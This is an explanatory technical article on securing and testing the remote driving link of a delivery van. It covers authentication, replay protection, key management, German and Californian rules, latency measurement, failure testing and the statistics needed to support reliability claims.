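The checks that catch random errors don't protect against an attacker, who can alter a command and calculate a matching check value. A message authentication code solves this because nobody can calculate it without a secret key. A random guess at a 128-bit code succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. Adding such a code to each of the van's hundred commands a second takes only 0.013 Mb/s.

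Authentication alone does not stop a replay. If an attacker records the command that releases the brake and transmits it an hour later, its authentication code is still valid. Each command therefore needs a number that the van accepts only once. It also needs a time stamp, because an attacker or a congested network can delay genuine commands and still deliver them in the right order. The van might discard steering commands more than 0.3 seconds old, but it should act on a stop command however late it arrives.

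The video needs the same protection as the commands. A driver shown yesterday's recording of an empty street will send genuine commands that are wrong for the street as it is now.

### Certificates and keys

Most systems prove identity with certificates, in which a trusted body called a certification authority confirms that a particular public key belongs to a particular van or station. The matching private key stays secret inside the device. When the station connects, the van sends it a random number. The station signs a message containing that number with its private key, and the van checks the signature using the public key in the certificate. The station checks the van in the same way. Both ends then agree on a temporary key to encrypt and authenticate everything they send.

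The German remote driving ordinance in the Bundesgesetzblatt requires this kind of mutual authentication. The certificate system must pass an audit against a guideline from the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. The link must use open, up-to-date standards, and the ordinance gives TLS 1.3, a protocol that also protects websites, as an example.

TLS normally runs over TCP, which delays steering commands whenever a packet is lost. DTLS, a related protocol, avoids this delay. TLS 1.3 can save time by sending data before the connection is fully established, but attackers can replay that data, so the van should not use this option for commands.

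Stolen keys are probably a greater danger than broken encryption. Under the ordinance, a vehicle's key store should be certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The store should also protect the certification authority's public key, because an attacker who replaced it could issue certificates that the vehicle would trust. Each remote driver must log in with a personal key, which makes it harder to misuse an unattended station.

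The company also has to replace and cancel keys. A van could lose its link in traffic if its certificate expires, so it should not start a journey that might outlast the certificate. Cancelling a stolen key is harder, because a van that cannot reach the certification authority may not receive the cancellation. Certificates that last only a day limit the damage, but the company must then be able to renew them daily.

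None of this stops an employee with a valid key from misusing it. The van should therefore enforce its own speed limit and keep its emergency braking active whatever the station commands. The ordinance forbids anyone to drive two vehicles at once. If the system also enforced this rule, someone with one stolen key could not control a whole fleet.

The ordinance requires a minimal risk manoeuvre when there is unauthorised access to the link, which makes sense if an intruder has got in. But if the van also stopped whenever it received a message without a valid signature, anyone with a transmitter could stop it. The van should ignore such messages and keep driving as long as the genuine link works. Jamming can still force it to stop, and encryption can't prevent that, so the fallback has to be safe even when an attacker chooses when to trigger it.

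### The drone video in Iraq

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used software costing as little as $26 to intercept live video from American Predator drones. US forces had found recordings on the militants' laptops. The drones sent some of their video unencrypted, so software designed to capture satellite downloads could pick it up.

Officials said they had no evidence that the militants had taken control of a drone. But someone who can see the drone's picture can learn which houses and roads it is watching, and may be able to leave in time. The downlink therefore needed protection even though the uplink appeared to be secure.

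American officials had known about the weakness since the 1990s, but assumed that local opponents would not know how to exploit it. Fixing it was also awkward because troops on the ground watched the video on portable receivers, each of which would have needed suitable equipment and keys. In 2012 *Wired* reported that no more than half of the Predator and Reaper fleet was fully encrypting its transmissions.

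The van's video is less sensitive, but it shows faces, front doors and who receives which parcels. A thief could also use it to learn when a van full of parcels is waiting for help in a quiet street. The company should encrypt the video from the van to the screen, including on the company's own network, and restrict which staff can watch it.

### Two ways to measure latency

Testing should begin with the delays from camera to screen and from control input to movement, because the results affect every later test. Researchers in Luxembourg have published two methods for measuring these delays, along with the source code. Both methods use a pair of Raspberry Pi 5s, which are small, cheap computers, so a regulator could check a company's figures at little cost.

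*Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier method. The team fixed magnets to the steering wheels at both ends and recorded when each one passed a Hall-effect sensor, which detects magnets. In 2026, Provost and colleagues replaced the magnets and Hall-effect sensors with the gyroscopes, lamp and light sensor used to measure the 499 ms total delay.

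| | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| Steering event | A magnet passes a sensor | The wheel starts to turn |
| Camera to screen | Not measured | Lamp in front of the camera, light sensor on the screen |
| Clocks | Internet time servers, about 0.3 ms apart on average | GPS, about 0.003 ms apart on average |
| Accuracy | 10–15 ms | About 4 ms for the whole loop |
| Median steering delay over 5G, car stationary | 931 ms | 311 ms |
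| Median steering delay over 5G at about 10 km/h | 768 and 815 ms | Not measured |

In stationary tests, the two methods gave results 620 ms apart, more than 40 times the stated error of either. Provost and colleagues explain that the older method registered movement only when the magnet reached the sensor, so any uneven movement of the car's steering wheel added to the delay. The newer method detects the start of the movement.

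A company should report both figures, because a driver who turns the wheel to avoid a cyclist needs the van to start turning quickly and to reach the right angle soon after. A steering system that begins to move after 0.3 seconds but takes another half-second to reach that angle would look good in the newer test and feel slow to drive.

Measuring a delay known to be almost zero is a good way to check the equipment. The team put both gyroscopes on the same steering wheel and placed the light sensor directly in front of the lamp. The system should then have measured no delay, but it measured 3.9 ms on average and 7.8 ms at most. The 4 ms accuracy figure comes from this test.

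The 2026 tests used a stationary car because cables connected the sensors to the computers. This may exaggerate the steering delay, since tyres resist turning more when a car is stationary. In the 2025 tests, the median delay fell by 163 ms once the car was moving, which Provost and colleagues attribute to lower resistance. A stationary test also misses the changes in signal that a moving car encounters.

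The two moving results differ by 47 ms, although the team used the same route and network and changed only the clock synchronisation method. Provost and colleagues credit this change for the lower figure, but ordinary variation between runs seems a more likely explanation, because their clocks were never more than 4.4 ms apart in the bench test. A single run is therefore not enough to show that a small change to the equipment has helped.

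Estimating rare delays takes more measurements than estimating typical ones. A set of 100 measurements has a 37 per cent chance of including none from the slowest 1 per cent, and with 300 the chance falls to 5 per cent. Neither method directly gives the figure that Germany limits, so a tester would also need to record when each command reaches the actuator.

### From the car park to the road

The next step is to survey coverage along the whole route, using the van's own antennas, on both networks and in both directions. In Germany, the company's application must explain how it determined coverage. The authority may also use real drives at different times of day and in different weather and traffic, but the ordinance does not require them. It should, because coverage can vary with the number of people using the network.

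A few drives can easily miss an unreliable spot. If the link fails at a particular junction on one pass in 20, ten passes have a 60 per cent chance of missing the fault. It takes 59 passes to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. The survey should therefore concentrate on places where a failure would be most dangerous, such as level crossings and busy junctions.

The company must then load the network with realistic traffic. The Luxembourg car sent about 1.4 Mb/s of video in the 2026 tests, while the van sends 20 Mb/s, so the car's network delay is a poor guide to the van's. A good test would put ten vans, or ten sets of their modems, at one junction during the evening rush and start all their cameras at once. Deliberately overloading a public network would be irresponsible, so the company should test more extreme conditions on a simulated network in a laboratory.

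After that, testers should break the link in every way they can, first on a closed track.

| Fault | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Disconnect each network in turn | The driver keeps control and sees that the backup has gone |
| Disconnect both networks | The van declares a lost link on time and carries out its fallback |
| Block only the commands | The station warns the driver, although the picture is still live |
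| Block only the video | The station marks the picture as old |
| Delay everything by one second | The station warns the driver, and the van discards old steering commands |
| Restore the link for a fifth of a second every four seconds | The van still declares a lost link |
| Switch off the station or its router | The van reacts as it does when both networks fail |
| Replay old commands or use a cancelled key | The van ignores the commands and stays under genuine control |

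A fallback that works in all ten tests could still fail up to a quarter of the time, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, at the same confidence, takes about 300 successes in a row. A company can run most of these tests automatically in simulation, but it should also run a good number with a real van, because simulated brakes do not wear or stick.

Finally, the tests need to be repeated with the people who will do the work. An engineer who knows when the link will fail will react much faster than an unwarned driver near the end of a night shift. The trial should include new staff and record how long each person takes to notice a fault. The German ordinance also requires companies to check their drivers' performance regularly, by accompanying or recording their drives or testing them in a simulator. Those checks would be a good time to introduce unannounced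 faults.

### How many hours a claim needs

Suppose the company claims that the van loses its link less than once per 1,000 hours. If lost links occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

P = e^(−λT).

If the link is lost at an average rate of exactly once per 1,000 hours, the chance of operating for 3,000 hours without losing it is e^(−3), or 5 per cent. A company that records no lost links in 3,000 hours can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below one per 1,000 hours. If it records any, it needs more hours to support the same claim.

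| Lost links observed | Hours needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A link has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. Even a link with a true loss rate of one per 10,000 hours has a 26 per cent chance of being lost at least once in 3,000 hours. The van would almost certainly fail, because even with completely independent networks and a decision time of 5 seconds, it would lose its link about seven times in 3,000 hours.

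The company must also decide in advance which hours count. Suppose it has 100 vans that each drive ten hours a day, and it restarts the count after every lost link. Even if the true rate is exactly one lost link per 1,000 hours, the fleet will record 3,000 hours in a row without a lost link after about 19 days on average. A reviewer should therefore ask for all the hours and all the lost links, not just the best run.

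The evidence should cover the full range of conditions in which the service will operate. A large fleet can collect 3,000 hours in three days, but three days in July provide no evidence about snow, a football match or a network upgrade in November. The vans also share the same masts, so testing a hundred vans for one day provides much less information than testing one van for a hundred days.

### When the route or the network changes

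The 3,000 hours are evidence about the link only on streets where the van has driven. Suppose the company adds a district that accounts for a tenth of its driving time, and the link there fails once every 50 hours. That district adds two lost links per 1,000 hours of total driving, so the original claim is false even if the link never fails on the old route. The company should keep separate records for each area and start each new area's count at zero. German authorities can require a safety driver for a set period, which would be a sensible way to collect the first few hundred hours.

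Changes to the network are harder to spot. A mobile operator can move a mast, update its software or give other customers priority without telling the company. The German ordinance requires the company to inform the state authority at once if any of the facts behind its application change, including the coverage map, but the company can only report changes it knows about. It would help to repeat part of the survey every month and to automatically compare each week's delays with those from the original tests.

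The company also has to report any change to the vehicle or its remote control equipment to the Federal Motor Transport Authority, and may not use the vehicle on public roads until the authority agrees. This protects the test evidence, but it gives companies a reason to delay fixing security flaws, because they can keep driving a van with a known flaw but must take it off the road once they install the fix, until the authority approves it. The authority should have a fast procedure for urgent security updates, with a short set of tests agreed in advance.

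### What to record in service

The German rules are a good starting point for logs. For events such as a broken link, they require the vehicle to store the delay and bandwidth, as well as its position, speed, software version, fault codes, the remote driver's certificate details and the commands sent to it.

The ordinance leaves two important gaps. It requires the vehicle to store these data, but a vehicle cannot record a command that never reached it. The station needs its own log, with a synchronised clock, so that investigators can compare what the driver sent with what arrived. The required data also do not include the video, so investigators would know how old the driver's picture was but not what it showed.

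For the van, the company should also log each network separately, in both directions, and record which mast the van is using. The same log should include failed logins and rejected commands, because a sudden increase may be the first sign of an attack. ICAO's standard requires comparable link logs for aircraft, but road services in California do not have to report how their links perform.

### California's failure and immobilisation reports

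Companies give California their delay figures in a safety case before they receive a permit. After that, the state relies partly on regular reports. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the 2026 testing rules, requires separate reports on system failures and on immobilised vehicles. According to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to manufacturers, monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026 for companies that are testing. Companies with public services report quarterly, with the first reports due by 30 September.

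| | System failures | Immobilised vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Monthly, with a test driver in the car | Monthly, without a driver |
| Public service | Quarterly, if a user must be ready to take over | Quarterly, if no user has to take over |
| What counts | A person took over because of a failure | The vehicle stopped in a traffic lane and someone had to retrieve or drive it |
| Is lost communication a listed cause? | Yes, in the testing rules | No |

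Under the testing rules, companies therefore have to report lost communication only when a person in the driver's seat has taken over, which is when losing a remote link matters least. An immobilisation report includes the time, place and length of the stop, how staff tried to move the vehicle, and whether it was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle. It does not have to give the cause. A company could mention a lost link in the narrative column of California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilization Reporting Template*, but the template calls for a description only if none of the listed circumstances applies.

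Many lost links will not be counted, because the definition covers only vehicles that stop in a traffic lane and have to be retrieved. It excludes a van that loses its link and parks at the kerb, or one that blocks the lane for ten minutes and then drives on by itself. In the San Francisco blackout, more than 96 per cent of Waymo's 1,593 long stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, so at most 63 would have met the definition.

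The state also stopped collecting reports of every disengagement, which is each time a test vehicle left autonomous mode. The California DMV explains that these reports included precautionary and routine interventions and did not provide meaningful safety insights. This criticism is fair because a cautious company could look worse than a careless one. But if a test driver takes over because the link is getting weak, before anything has failed, the takeover may no longer appear in the state's data.

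Analysts can still find patterns in the reports. The coordinates have four decimal places, which is about 11 metres from north to south, so repeated stops under the same bridge would stand out. If 20 vehicles stopped across a city within five minutes, a failed network or server would be an obvious possible cause. The form's question about groups covers only vehicles within 50 metres of each other, but analysts could find wider failures by sorting the reports by time. Companies must also report the distance they drive, so the state can calculate immobilisations per mile.

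Even so, a low rate would not show that a company's links are reliable, because its vehicles may cope well without them. Companies could add the state of the link and the time of the last message to each immobilisation report at very little cost, which would make the reports far more useful.

### A checklist for the example van

A reviewer deciding whether the van may operate with remote driving and remote assistance should ask for the following.

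| Subject | Evidence to request | Reason to send it back |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Everything that remote staff may do | Someone called an assistant steers or brakes in real time |
| Delay | Loop delay on the route, where it starts and ends, and the time until the wheels turn | The company gives only an average or only the network's share |
| Coverage | Results by network, direction, place and time of day | The only evidence is a mobile operator's published map |
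| Load | A test with as many vans at one junction as the service might send there | The test used one van or a lighter video stream |
| Shared faults | Every mast, cable, power supply and router that both networks use | The company assumes that the networks are independent |
| Lost link | The decision time, and recordings of each type of failure | Testers only ever cut both directions at once |
| Keys | Who can issue and cancel them, and a test with a cancelled key | A stolen key would keep working for weeks |
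| Old commands | A replay test, and an age limit for steering commands | The van obeys a recorded command |
| Video | Proof of encryption from van to screen, and a list of who can watch | An outsider can receive a usable picture |
| Staff | Results for each person, including new staff and night shifts | The company reports only the average |
| Lost-link rate | All hours and all lost links, separated by area | The count restarted after a failure |
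| Changes | A list of changes that require new tests | Nobody checks whether the mobile network has changed |
| Logs | Matching records from the van and the station | Only the van keeps a record |
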